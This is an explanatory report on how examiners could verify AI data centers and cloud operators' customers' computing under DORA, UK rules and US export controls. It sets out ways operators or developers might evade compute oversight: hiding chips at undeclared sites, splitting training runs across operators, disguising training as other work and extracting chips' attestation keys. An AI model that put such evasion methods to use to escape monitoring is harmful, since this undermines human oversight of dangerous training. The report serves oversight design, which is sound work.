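| Examine records and take copies | Yes | With consent |
| Interview people who agree to it | Yes | With consent |
| Summon the company's representatives | Yes | No |
| Request records of telephone and data traffic | Yes | No |
| Enter premises | Yes | With consent |
| Seal premises or records | Yes | No |

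The right to take copies removes one of the main restrictions on the 2019 visit. Officials normally give reasonable notice before an inspection, but may arrive unannounced if notice would make the inspection ineffective.

Outside the EU, officials can inspect a facility only if the company consents and the local authorities do not object. If European officials wanted to inspect the facility in Virginia, Amazon could still refuse. The officials would then have to rely on documents they could obtain elsewhere and account for the missing evidence in their recommendations.

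A company may decline a "simple request" for information, but any answer it gives must not be misleading. If it ignores a formal decision, the lead overseer can impose a daily penalty of up to 1 percent of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. For a company with annual turnover of €100 billion, the maximum would be about €2.7 million a day, or roughly €500 million over six months, which is about half a percent of its annual turnover.

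These penalties apply to companies that withhold information, obstruct an inspection, or fail to report what they have done about a recommendation, but not to companies that reject the recommendation itself. A company has 60 days to say it will comply or explain why it won't, and the overseer can publicly name it if the explanation is inadequate. As a last resort, national regulators can order financial firms to suspend or end their use of the service. That would be a drastic step against a large cloud company, since its customers might have nowhere suitable to move quickly. European officials therefore have stronger powers to get evidence than to make the company act on it.

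### The British regime

In the United Kingdom, the Treasury decides which suppliers are critical, usually on the advice of regulators. Its first four designations took effect on July 13, 2026, and cover European subsidiaries of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversee them jointly.

Under the regulators' rules, each company must assess its own compliance in writing every year. It must also test whether it could keep providing its most important services to financial firms during a severe but plausible disruption, such as the loss of several data centers in one region. When a serious incident occurs, it must notify the regulators and the affected financial firms, and update them as it learns more.

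A scenario test can give an examiner better evidence than a written policy. If a company says it can restore a service within two hours, the test records should show how long the restoration took. But a company could make itself look resilient by testing for the loss of one data center when the greater danger was a faulty software update that disabled them all. An examiner would have to check both the result and whether the company had picked a hard enough test. Examiners face a similar problem with banks' own risk models.

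Financial firms remain responsible for managing their own technology contracts even when a supplier has been designated, and the European authorities take the same position. British and European officials agreed in January 2026 to cooperate on this oversight, which should help when the same company serves both places.

### What the authorities have published

As of early December 2026, neither the European nor the British authorities appear to have released findings about an individual cloud company. We can infer little from this about the companies' condition. British regulators began overseeing their first four companies less than six months ago. In the EU, a lead overseer has three months after an inspection to adopt recommendations, which it sends to the company and its customers' regulators. The public might never hear about a serious weakness if the company promised to fix it.

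The published figures mostly concern failures at financial firms. Walker (2026) reported in *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* that outside suppliers accounted for a third of the technology failures in the first annual report under DORA. Tuominen (2026) wrote in *Upgrading banks’ capacity to deal with digital risks* that changes to banks' IT systems caused 38 percent of the major incidents they reported in 2025. Tuominen is on the Supervisory Board of the European Central Bank, which oversees the euro area's largest banks and contributes staff to the DORA teams.

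Such figures can help overseers decide where to look, but they don't show what an examiner found inside a cloud company. Tuominen wrote in March that the European regime had been fully operational since January and would focus particularly on subcontracting and how suppliers deliver critical services.

### Do these powers reach what customers compute?

Financial regulators' oversight does not cover the services that most customers of a compute operator receive. The European Supervisory Authorities state in their guide that their oversight excludes issues with services to customers outside regulated finance. DORA inspections extend to the systems and data that a company uses to serve financial firms, or that contribute to those services. The British regulators also confine their oversight to the resilience of services to UK financial firms, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to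 begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury*.

Under DORA, European officials can request records of "data traffic" from a cloud company only to carry out their duties, which concern the risks that the company poses to financial firms. They couldn't use this power simply to find out whether a customer was training a dangerous AI model.

Some systems serve every customer, which makes the boundary less clear. A cloud company may run a bank's and a start-up's virtual machines on the same hypervisor. A start-up that could break out of its virtual machine and read the bank's data would be a risk to the bank. Overseers could examine how well the company separates its customers, and after an attack they might ask what it knew about the attacker. They could do most of this without learning what the start-up normally runs.

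Officials have a better claim to examine a bank's own workloads, subject to privacy and confidentiality law. But the European overseers' main task is still to assess how the cloud company manages technology risk, and a regulator that wants to know how a bank's lending model works can ask the bank.

The limits may be harder to draw if regulators designate AI developers. Business Quarter reports that officials at a conference in Paris on December 2, 2026, said specialist developers were likely to meet the DORA criteria in future. Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, said AI companies had expressed interest in joining. The authorities have set no timetable, and the current list does not include Anthropic or OpenAI.

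Suppose banks relied on a developer's model to screen payments for fraud. Overseers could examine whether the service would stay available and whether the developer protected the model from tampering. They might also argue that they need to see how the developer trained the model, because training affects the quality of the service. The developer could reply that this doesn't entitle them to examine an experimental model that no bank uses. DORA gives the overseers a much stronger case for examining the fraud model than the experimental one, even though the experimental one might pose the greater danger to the public.

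Designation also depends on how much financial firms rely on a supplier. An operator that rents chips only to AI developers might never qualify directly, however many chips it has. If banks came to depend on one of those developers, overseers could look into the operator as a subcontractor, but mainly to check whether it could keep the banks' service running.

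## What can an examiner verify about the building and the chips?

An examiner with full access to a data center could check most physical facts about it roughly as bank examiners check loans, by comparing the operator's records with the equipment on the floor and with documents held by suppliers, utilities and landlords. To assess workload risk, the examiner would want to know how much computing the operator can do and how much of that computing can be traced in the records.

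### Counting the chips

An operator might report 50,000 AI chips in one data center, in 6,250 servers of eight chips each. Every chip has a serial number, so the examiner can ask for the full list and compare it with invoices, shipping records and, for imported machines, customs declarations. Copies from the supplier are better evidence than the operator's own, because the operator can't edit them.

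On site, the examiner picks servers from the operator's list and finds them on the floor, which tests whether the reported chips exist. The examiner also picks servers on the floor and looks them up in the list to test whether the operator left any out. A lender that has accepted the chips as collateral cares mostly about the first test. The second matters more for workload risk, since an operator with something to hide would report too few chips.

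Sampling works well for the first test. If 2 percent of the listed servers were missing, a random sample of 150 would include at least one of them about 95 percent of the time. But sampling can't detect chips in a room the examiner doesn't know about.

Labels on equipment can also be false. Records from five US cases about the alleged smuggling of Nvidia equipment to China describe relabeled goods, according to a summary in EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). An examiner can more safely rely on the serial number stored in the chip, which a running server can report. Some newer chips also offer attestation, a signed statement about the chip's identity and the software loaded on it.

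A chip count shows only what was in the building on the day of the visit. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that inspectors count the chips and then set up security cameras, mainly to make sure that declared chips don't leave. Repairs are an obvious excuse for taking chips out, so an examiner would also match the serial numbers of removed chips with the manufacturer's record of returns.

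### Power, cooling and cables

The electrical equipment limits how many chips a building can run. Suppose each busy chip, with its share of the server, draws 1.2 kilowatts, and cooling and other overheads add a fifth. (All power figures here and below are illustrative.) The 50,000 chips then need 72 megawatts. The examiner can compare this with the utility's connection agreement and the ratings of the transformers. If the building has a 100-megawatt connection, the spare 28 megawatts could supply about 19,000 hidden chips. The spare capacity doesn't prove that these chips exist, because operators often build for expansion.

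The cooling system provides a second estimate of how much electricity the building uses. Servers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, and in a water-cooled building an engineer can calculate that heat from the water's flow and rise in temperature. If the meters record 60 megawatts going in and the cooling system removes 72 megawatts of heat, some of the power is probably bypassing the meters, perhaps from a generator on site. An operator would have to falsify both sets of readings to hide the extra power. The comparison is less precise where outside air does much of the cooling, and a discrepancy of a few percent may just be measurement error.

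Network links show which chips can work together. A large training run spreads a model over thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so it normally needs very fast connections. The US executive order of 2023 took this into account. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes the order's reporting rule as applying to clusters with networking above 100 gigabits per second and a capacity above 10²⁰ operations per second. An examiner can compare the operator's network plan with the cables and with the settings of the switches that direct traffic.

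Staff could change those settings or move cables after the visit. Scher and Thiergart propose a more lasting restriction: giving each group of, for example, 128 chips fast internal links but a very slow connection to everything else. The slow connection could carry the text that users exchange with a finished model, but not the much larger amount of data needed to train a model across many groups. They think operators could do this with minor changes to existing technology, though someone would have to keep monitoring the hardware.

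### Who can get in, and who owns what

To check physical security, an examiner compares the operator's access rules with badge records, camera footage and staff rosters. If a badge opened the server room while its owner was on vacation, the operator should be able to explain why. The examiner can also test the doors. These checks won't expose a bribed technician with a valid badge, so it also helps to compare what staff carried out of the building with their repair orders.

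An examiner would check ownership through documents. The land register shows who owns the building, the lease shows who rents it, and the electricity contract shows who pays for power. Loan agreements may list the chips by serial number. The lender wants that list to be right because it may have to seize the chips. Comparing several lenders' lists could also show that an operator has pledged the same chips twice. But the tenant named in a lease may be a shell company, or may have sublet the room. In a building with several tenants, an examiner might need separate documents for each locked cage of servers.

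### A ledger of chip-hours

An inventory shows what the operator has, but not how much the operator used it. For that, the closest thing to a balance sheet would be a ledger of chip-hours, each of which is one chip available or in use for one hour. It would cover a period, such as a quarter, whereas a balance sheet describes a single day. The rule is simple:

available hours = hours sold + hours used internally + idle hours + hours lost to faults

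Over 90 days, 50,000 chips provide 50,000 × 90 × 24 = 108 million chip-hours. The examiner might find the following:

| Entry | Million chip-hours | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Available | 108 | Chip inventory |
| Sold to customers | 70 | Contracts and invoices |
| Used internally | 25 | The operator's job records |
| Idle or faulty | 8 | Telemetry and repair orders |
| **Unexplained** | **5** | |

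Ansari rates billing records and related data as usable now, because cloud companies routinely record chip-hours, chip types and power draw for commercial reasons. Scher and Thiergart call the general method "compute accounting". In their version, the data center keeps a register of what its chips did, lets inspectors verify it, and then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a prohibited training run.

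The 5 million unexplained hours are less than 5 percent of the total and may have an innocent cause. If 5,000 of the chips entered service 42 days into the quarter, that would account for the whole gap, since 5,000 × 42 × 24 is about 5 million. Free trials and poor maintenance records could also contribute.

But 5 million hours is equivalent to about 2,300 chips running nonstop for the quarter. At a sustained 10¹⁵ operations per second per chip, that would come to 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations, above the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵. A ledger that is 95 percent complete could therefore miss an entire training run of the kind the threshold is meant to catch.

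A dishonest operator would probably add the 5 million hours to another entry to make the ledger balance, so the examiner has to test each entry. Customers can confirm how many hours they bought, much as borrowers can confirm what they owe a bank. Repair orders and returns support the entry for hours lost to faults. The 25 million internal hours are the hardest to check because no outsider has a matching record, and an AI developer with its own cluster might record nearly all its hours as internal.

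Chip-hours are also harder to add up than dollars, because a new chip may do several times as much arithmetic in an hour as an old one. An operator with a mix of chips therefore needs a separate ledger for each chip model.

### Checking the ledger against the electricity meter

A busy chip uses much more power than an idle one. Transistors consume energy whenever they switch, and a chip doing AI work switches billions of them and moves large amounts of data to and from memory. An idle chip slows down and can turn off some of its circuits, but it still leaks some current and has to keep its memory refreshed. The examiner can therefore use power readings to check whether the chips were idle when the operator says they were. The utility's meter is especially helpful because the utility needs accurate readings for its bills.

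Suppose that a chip and its share of the server draw 1.2 kilowatts when busy, as before, and 0.3 when idle. If the 5 million unexplained hours were idle, the quarter had 95 million busy hours and 13 million idle or faulty ones, and the servers should have used about 118 gigawatt-hours. If those hours were busy, the servers should have used about 122 gigawatt-hours, a difference of under 4 percent.

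That difference is too small to be conclusive. If busy chips drew 1.15 kilowatts on average instead of 1.2, the second total would fall to about 117 gigawatt-hours, slightly below the first. Customers also leave chips idle after paying for them. If chips sat idle for a tenth of the 70 million hours customers bought, the servers would use about 6 gigawatt-hours less, more than enough to hide a secret workload in the unexplained hours. A meter at the edge of the site adds uncertainty because it also measures the power used for cooling, which varies with the weather.

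The meter is much more useful for detecting large lies. An operator that recorded 40 million busy hours as idle would have to explain an extra 36 gigawatt-hours of electricity. The examiner can improve the check by metering the servers separately from the cooling and comparing shorter periods. Knowing each chip's power draw would also help, but that data comes from the operator's telemetry rather than the utility's records.

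### Locating chips by timing signals

Between visits, an examiner might want to know that the chips haven't been moved. Satellite navigation isn't much use for this because, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains, GPS signals often can't get through a data center's walls, and someone could fake them. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early comparison of the options, found schemes based on signal delay more promising.

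These schemes rely on trusted "landmark" servers at known locations. A landmark sends the chip a message, the chip returns a reply signed with its secret key, and the landmark times the round trip. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If a landmark in Singapore gets a reply in 5 milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 1,000 kilometers there and back, so the chip is no more than 500 kilometers away. It could be in Malaysia, but not in mainland China, which is more than 2,000 kilometers from Singapore. Replies to several landmarks narrow the area further. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a successful demonstration with Nvidia's H100 chips.

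The owner can delay a reply but can't make it travel faster than light, so they can make a chip seem farther from a landmark than it is, but not nearer. Ordinary network congestion has the same effect. If the reply took 25 milliseconds, the chip might still be in Malaysia, but the test could no longer rule out China. A forum post, *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location*, tested the method and warned of frequent false alarms for chips that hadn't moved. Repeating the test and keeping the fastest reply should help.

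Accuracy also depends on having landmarks nearby. AI Frontiers cites research that fewer than 500 landmarks could give good results worldwide. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to a press report cited in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is usually enough to identify the country, but not to distinguish two data centers in the same city. A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it, because a customer can rent a chip from another continent.

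The most serious weakness is the secret key. Anyone who extracted the key from a chip could install it in a machine in Malaysia and ship the chip elsewhere, and the machine would pass every test. Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* proposes identifying chips by small physical differences instead. Their prototype recognized chips with up to 100 percent accuracy, but only in small tests.

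### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, has a tool called Fleet Intelligence that could provide some of this evidence. In December 2025, Reuters reported that the company had built an optional software update to show roughly which country a chip was in. An Nvidia official said the software would use the time delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers. The Standard's reprint of the story, *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*, gives no accuracy in miles.

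Nvidia's technical pages describe a more ordinary tool for managing chips. The operator installs a small program on its servers, which sends Nvidia an inventory of the chips and their telemetry. The tool also checks daily whether anyone has tampered with the chips' built-in software. The pages don't mention timing signals. NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide* tells operators to sort their machines into "compute zones" by location, but an examiner shouldn't treat a location that the operator entered as independent evidence. EconoTimes reports that the tool does estimate location partly from signal delays, so Nvidia may have added this feature without documenting it publicly.

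On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require the tool for "neoclouds" outside the United States, newer cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI chips. Nvidia said customers could use the tool to verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency responsible for export controls. At the time, the tool covered more than 100,000 chips, about twice as many as the data center in the example. Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia gave no start date and did not say what would happen to companies that refused. Attestation works on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips but not on the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, so an examiner would have weaker evidence of a Hopper chip's identity.

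Three days later Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia's chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang mentions Fleet Intelligence but concedes that "no company alone can stop smuggling". A smuggler has no reason to install Fleet Intelligence. Still, if 500 registered chips suddenly stopped reporting, an examiner would know which serial numbers to look for.

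Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks for advanced chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for it, notes that the bill doesn't prescribe a technology and would accept periodic on-site audits. Audits would work for data centers that keep their machines off the internet, where timing signals can't reach them.

### Chips at undeclared sites

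The ledger covers only the chips the operator declares. If the operator in the example had another 5,000 chips in a warehouse across the border, its 108 million chip-hours could still balance.

Large sites are hard to hide. Satellite images of a new 72-megawatt data center would probably show months of construction, an electrical substation and rows of cooling equipment. Officials could compare them with the list of declared sites. Ansari adds that infrared images can reveal undeclared data centers by their heat. But factories also give off heat, and an image of a roof can't show whether the servers inside contain AI chips or run an ordinary company's email.

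Utilities' records can reveal a customer that draws tens of megawatts day and night for no obvious reason. They are less useful for smaller sites. On the figures used above, 500 chips would need only 0.7 megawatts, which a factory could easily hide in its normal consumption. Ansari reports that training BLOOM, a language model released in 2022, took about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts. The largest training runs now need far more, but a developer could divide one among several sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that groups of around 5,000 chips might jointly carry out a large run, so officials facing a determined government might have to monitor fairly small data centers. An operator could also avoid the utility by generating its own power, though it would then need fuel deliveries.

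For these reasons, Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret buildings. Only a few companies make advanced AI chips, so officials could start with the number that left the factories. If a country received a million chips, and its declared sites held 940,000 and had scrapped 20,000, officials would know that 40,000 were missing, even without knowing where they were. The method depends on honest sales records and on inspectors reaching the chips before smugglers do. Sellers also may not know where their chips end up. Huang testified that he had not believed that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, was diverting chips to China, and that Nvidia was still investigating after press reports raised questions about it.

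An examiner responsible for a single operator can also trace its spending. Chips and electricity are expensive, and the operator's bank statements should show what it paid for them. A payment to an unfamiliar landlord, or an invoice for 55,000 chips when the inventory lists 50,000, could lead the examiner to an undeclared site faster than a satellite would. This method fails if a separate company with hidden owners bought the chips. Even if the examiner found every site and accounted for every hour, the ledger would show only how much the chips computed, not what they computed.

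## What do an operator's records show about its customers' work?

A cloud company keeps records on its customers because it has to bill them, maintain its machines and catch fraud. An examiner could usually learn from those records who rented the chips, how many and for how long. With a few assumptions, the examiner could also estimate how much arithmetic the customer did. Finding out what the work was for is much harder, and a customer can also hide the size of the work by splitting it among several operators.

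### What a cloud company keeps

Suppose an AI start-up has rented 20,000 chips from a cloud company for 90 days, and an examiner asks the cloud company for all its records on the start-up.

The account record identifies the start-up. Heim and colleagues read the privacy policies of large and small operators and interviewed six operators. They report that operators collect names, addresses, government identity documents, tax numbers, bank details and the internet addresses from which users log in, but warn that customers can fake much of this. A bank transfer is better evidence of identity than a name on a form because a bank has already checked the payer, though the payer may be a shell company.

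The billing record shows which chips the start-up reserved and how many hours it used them. Heim and colleagues consider this information very difficult or impossible for a customer to falsify, since the operator assigns the machines. The same information supports the "sold" entry in a chip-hour ledger.

Network records show how much data moved in and out and which addresses it went to, but encryption normally hides the content. If the start-up copied in a huge dataset and then exchanged little with the outside world for weeks, it may have been training a model. Constant small exchanges with thousands of addresses would suggest it was serving users.

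Support tickets are less complete but can be more revealing. If the start-up asked for help because a job on 16,000 chips crashed whenever it saved the model, the examiner would know that the start-up was training a large model. But a customer with something to hide can leave out such details or solve the problem itself.

The company normally doesn't keep the start-up's code, data or training-run settings. Heim and colleagues note that this is by design, because customers expect confidentiality. The company may also have deleted some of its other records. If it kept network logs for only 30 days, an examiner who came at the end of the quarter would find two-thirds of the quarter's logs gone.

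### From managed services to floor space

How much an operator knows depends heavily on what it sells. An examiner can learn the most from a managed AI service, in which the customer uploads data and the operator's software trains or runs the model. The operator has a record of each job and often stores the model and the data too. At the other extreme, an operator that only rents out space has a lease, an electricity bill and a list of people who entered the room.

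| Record | Managed AI service | Virtual machines | Whole machines | Floor space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and payment | Yes | Yes | Yes | Tenant only |
| Chips and hours | For each job | For each customer | For each customer | No |
| Network traffic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if the landlord supplies the connection |
| Readings from the chips | Yes | Often | Some | No |
| Type of job | Yes | Not directly | Not directly | No |
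| Model and data | Often | Not normally | No | No |

The largest training runs tend to be on the right-hand side of this table. A developer that can afford 20,000 chips usually has engineers who want to control the software, so it has little need for a managed service. Examiners would therefore find better records for small customers than for the large ones they most want to understand.

Resale makes the records even less informative. If the cloud company rents its chips to a reseller, which rents them to the start-up, the cloud company's records name only the reseller. The reseller knows who the start-up is but may never have seen the machines. An examiner would need both companies' records, and the two companies may be in different countries.

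### What seemed feasible in 2024, and what has changed

Heim and colleagues rated how well operators could perform several checks with 2024 technology. Two years later, Ansari reviewed many of the same methods and was more concerned about coordination between companies and about cheating.

| Task | Heim and colleagues, 2024 | Ansari, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep records of customers and their usage | Highly feasible | Usable now, but confined to one operator at a time |
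| Verify a large customer's identity | Likely feasible with a rigorous process | Needs more engineering work, and coordination between operators |
| Recognize large-scale training or inference | Likely feasible | Usable if customers cooperate |
| Estimate how much computing a customer used | Feasible | No independent check on the totals that developers report |

The last entry refers to the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. Ansari found that all three relied on developers' own figures and that none had set up an independent technical way to check them. The obstacle to checking is partly institutional, because operators already have most of the data needed for a rough check.

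Heim and colleagues were much less optimistic about verifying the particular code or data in a workload. They thought this impossible without looking at the code or data directly, unless confidential computing could supply proof. For the same reason, an operator couldn't block one particular model, though it could easily cut off a customer.

### Turning hours into operations

Legal thresholds for training count operations, while operators bill for hours. Heim and colleagues call the conversion from one to the other "compute accounting":

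operations = chips × peak speed × share of peak achieved × seconds

Suppose each of the start-up's 20,000 chips can do at most 10¹⁵ operations per second and achieves 40 percent of that on average. Ninety days are 7,776,000 seconds, so the total is 20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000, or about 6.2 × 10²⁵ operations. If the start-up used all of these operations to train one model, the total would be about six times the European threshold.

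The number of chips and the time in seconds come from the bill. The manufacturer publishes the peak speed, but that speed depends on the number format. Many AI chips do about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so an operator that assumed the wrong format could be off by a factor of two.

The share of peak is harder to determine because it depends on the customer's software. Chips lose time waiting for data, waiting for each other and restarting after faults. If the operator knew only that the share was between 30 and 50 percent, its estimate would range from 4.7 × 10²⁵ to 7.8 × 10²⁵ operations. If it knew nothing about the share, it could calculate only a ceiling, about 1.6 × 10²⁶, by assuming that the chips always ran at full speed. The operator therefore couldn't rule out from the bill alone that the start-up crossed the 10²⁶ threshold in the 2023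 US order. Readings from the chips would narrow the range.

Even an exact total wouldn't show how the start-up divided the work. The same 6.2 × 10²⁵ operations could be one large training run, ten smaller ones or three months of answering users' questions. The total is only an upper limit on the size of any single workload.

The operator can still use the estimate to test what the customer says. Training a model of the usual kind takes about six operations for each parameter (a number the model learns) and each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. If the start-up said it had trained a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, that would account for 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, only a tenth of the estimate. The start-up might have a good explanation for the rest, such as failed runs, experiments or work for its own users, but the operator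 couldn't confirm it from the bill.

### When a customer uses two operators

Suppose the start-up also rents another 20,000 chips from a second operator for the same 90 days and uses them equally well. Its total is then 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, above the 10²⁶ threshold. Each operator would correctly estimate 6.2 × 10²⁵ operations for its own chips, but neither would have a record of the other half.

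The 2023 order is no longer in force, but the threshold still matters. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) points out that California's SB 53 regulates developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and sets penalties of up to $1 million for violations. Such thresholds apply to a model's entire training, so a developer can't escape them by changing operators halfway. But if the developer doesn't report the model, no single operator's records will show the omission.

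A developer can divide a training run among operators in time or in space. To divide it in time, the developer trains the model at one operator for a while, then copies the partly trained model to another and continues there. This is the easier method, because the training hardly changes. To divide it in space, the developer trains copies of the model at several operators at once and regularly combines them. That used to require a very fast connection between the sites, but newer methods combine the copies much less often. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) gives the example of INTELLECT-1, whose developers trained it over the internet and combined the copies only once every 38 minutes.

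Both methods leave traces. Moving a half-finished model with 400 billion parameters means transferring about 800 gigabytes if each parameter needs two bytes. Copies in different data centers have to exchange data repeatedly, so an operator could look at the volume of traffic and the addresses at the other end. But cloud customers often move that much data for ordinary reasons, and a developer can lengthen the time between exchanges to make the pattern harder to spot. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* concludes that detection would be difficult unless operators shared information.

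### Could operators put the pieces together?

Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, are more hopeful. "Compute structuring" is their term for splitting or disguising a workload to avoid regulation. Their optimism depends on five assumptions:

- Fewer than ten cloud companies can host the training of a leading model.
- These companies record each workload's hardware, hours, power use and network traffic without reading its code.
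- They verify who their customers are.
- They report large workloads to each other or to a central body.
- A developer wants to finish training within about 18 months.

The last assumption makes the task easier. Seferis and Fist aim to slow secret training rather than prevent it. They would be satisfied if a developer had to split the run into pieces so small that it took three years or more, because by then other models would have overtaken the one being trained.

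They acknowledge that companies do only part of this reporting today, and they expect the main difficulties to be political. Reporting is also the assumption that matters most for the start-up, because if both operators sent their figures to the same body, that body could easily add them up.

The assumption of fewer than ten companies looks weaker. It may be true of companies that can host a whole training run, but many more could host a tenth of one. Seferis and Fist discuss experiments with divided training that used only four servers of eight chips each, and say that nobody knew whether the method would work for leading models. If it works well, more companies would have to report.

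The method also requires each operator to recognize training. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) warns that the defense fails if customers can disguise training as something else, because the central body would then be adding up the wrong workloads. Adding up all computing would avoid this problem but include many large customers who never train a model.

### Two precedents from banking

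Banks have a similar problem with borrowers who owe money to several lenders. In many countries, banks report their loans to a credit register, often run by the central bank, and can look up how much an applicant already owes. The euro area's AnaCredit database, for example, covers companies that owe a bank at least €25,000. The United States has no public register of this kind, but its bank regulators jointly review large loans that several banks share.

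A register for computing could work in much the same way. Each operator would report the customer, the type of chip and the number of chip-hours, and the register would add together the two halves of the start-up's run. It wouldn't need any information about the code. Seferis and Fist suggest that operators could protect privacy by reporting an identifier instead of the customer's legal name. This works only if both operators use the same identifier for the same customer. If the start-up rented the second batch of chips through a subsidiary, the register would also need to record who owned the subsidiary.

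Operators might hesitate to join because they compete with each other, and a list of who rents how many chips would be valuable to a rival. Egan and Heim recommend in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that the US government publish guidance on how operators can share such information without breaking antitrust law. A government-run register would reduce this problem, since operators wouldn't have to see each other's entries.

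Reports of suspicious transactions work differently, because a bank can file one without knowing the customer's total. A US bank must report most cash transactions above $10,000. It must also report smaller ones if it suspects that someone has split a large sum to stay below that limit, which is a crime, but it doesn't have to prove this. The authorities receive reports from many banks and may notice that several concern the same person.

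In Egan and Heim's scheme, as Ansari describes it, operators would similarly track each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at certain fractions of the legal threshold. A warning at half of 10²⁶ would alert both of the start-up's operators, since each recorded 6.2 × 10²⁵. The start-up could avoid this by splitting its work among five operators, each recording about 2.5 × 10²⁵. A lower warning level would catch that too, but it would also produce reports about many more ordinary customers.

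Operators also know less than banks about what suspicious behavior looks like. Banks and prosecutors have learned from decades of money-laundering cases, but nobody has published a comparable set of cases about hidden training runs. An operator might report every customer who moves a large file and stops renting soon afterward, and almost all of those reports would be useless.

### Why operators don't have loan files

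A bank loses money if a borrower can't repay, so it has its own reason to find out what the money is for. A sensible bank would keep loan files even if no examiner checked them.

An operator that charges by the hour needs to know that the customer will pay and won't damage the machines. If the customer pays in advance, the operator earns the same amount whether the chips design medicines, generate advertisements or train a dangerous model. Asking about the purpose takes staff time and may annoy the customer. It is especially awkward when the operator also develops AI models, because the customer may suspect a competitor of trying to learn its methods. Knowing more could also make it harder for the operator to deny responsibility if something went wrong.

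Operators do sometimes have business reasons to examine their customers. Heim and colleagues found that operators often study the technical behavior of workloads to run their services more efficiently. An operator also has reason to look for customers who pay with stolen cards. And if it buys thousands of chips to serve one start-up with a five-year contract, it takes a risk much like a lender's, so it will want to see the start-up's accounts, investors and business plan. An examiner might find that file useful, but the operator compiles it to judge whether the start-up can pay for five years. A plan to sell access to a very capable model could greatly improve the operator's finances and still harm everyone else.

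The files that banks keep under money-laundering law are a closer parallel. A bank can profit from a launderer's deposits for years, so it has little financial reason to ask where the money came from. Banks ask because the law requires it and regulators punish those that don't. Governments that want operators to keep files on what customers are doing will probably have to require it too.

Heim and colleagues describe what such a file might contain. A customer that wanted enough chips to train a leading model would have to prove its identity, then declare what it intended to do. The operator would compare the declaration with the measured usage and investigate if they didn't match. An examiner could review these records, but nearly all the evidence of a workload's purpose would come from the customer, whereas a loan file also has evidence from people who have no reason to help the borrower,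 such as appraisers and tax authorities.

### The US proposal of 2024

In January 2024, the US Department of Commerce proposed know-your-customer rules for American cloud companies. The companies would have to verify the identities of their foreign customers and tell the government when one of them trained a highly capable model. The proposal did not cover American customers.

The department does not appear to have finalized the proposal. The part about training reports relied on the revoked 2023 order. Some of the authority for identity checks came from an earlier order, so the revocation didn't necessarily rule them out.

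Checking a customer's identity can take a lot of work. Heim and colleagues point to banks' "enhanced due diligence" on risky customers, which can include commissioning an intelligence report on a company's ultimate owners. They argue that operators could afford this for AI because so few customers rent enough chips to train a leading model. A state-backed customer with a convincing front company might still pass these checks.

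Since then, the US government has approached the problem through export controls. These didn't originally cover renting, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not treat cloud services as exports, according to *House passes Remote Access Security Act to limit adversaries remote access* (2026). So a Chinese company that couldn't buy an advanced chip could rent one in another country. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would let BIS regulate remote access directly. The same month, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) required buyers of certain chips in China to run know-your-customer checks to prevent unauthorized remote use. In June, trade lawyers advised exporters to trace their customers' ultimate owners (*BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau headquartered*, 2026).

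### The rule of November 2026

A broader rule took effect on November 19, 2026. BIS (2026) said the rule would stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around chip restrictions. It still regulates the chips rather than the cloud service. Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an exporter needs a license to send advanced chips to an overseas data center if it knows that the data center will provide a "significant volume" of computing to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China or Russia.

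A data center's owner or operator may need a license if the data center starts serving such companies after it has received the chips. Data centers that were already serving them when BIS published the rule have 90 days to get a license or "face future export restrictions". BIS also requires data centers and chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" on customers, including checking whether anyone in the restricted countries indirectly owns or controls them.

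Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip capacity used in export law. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) cites an estimate that this equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. If each chip has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second and runs at 40 percent of that, 750 chips would need just over a year to reach the European threshold of 10²⁵ operations.

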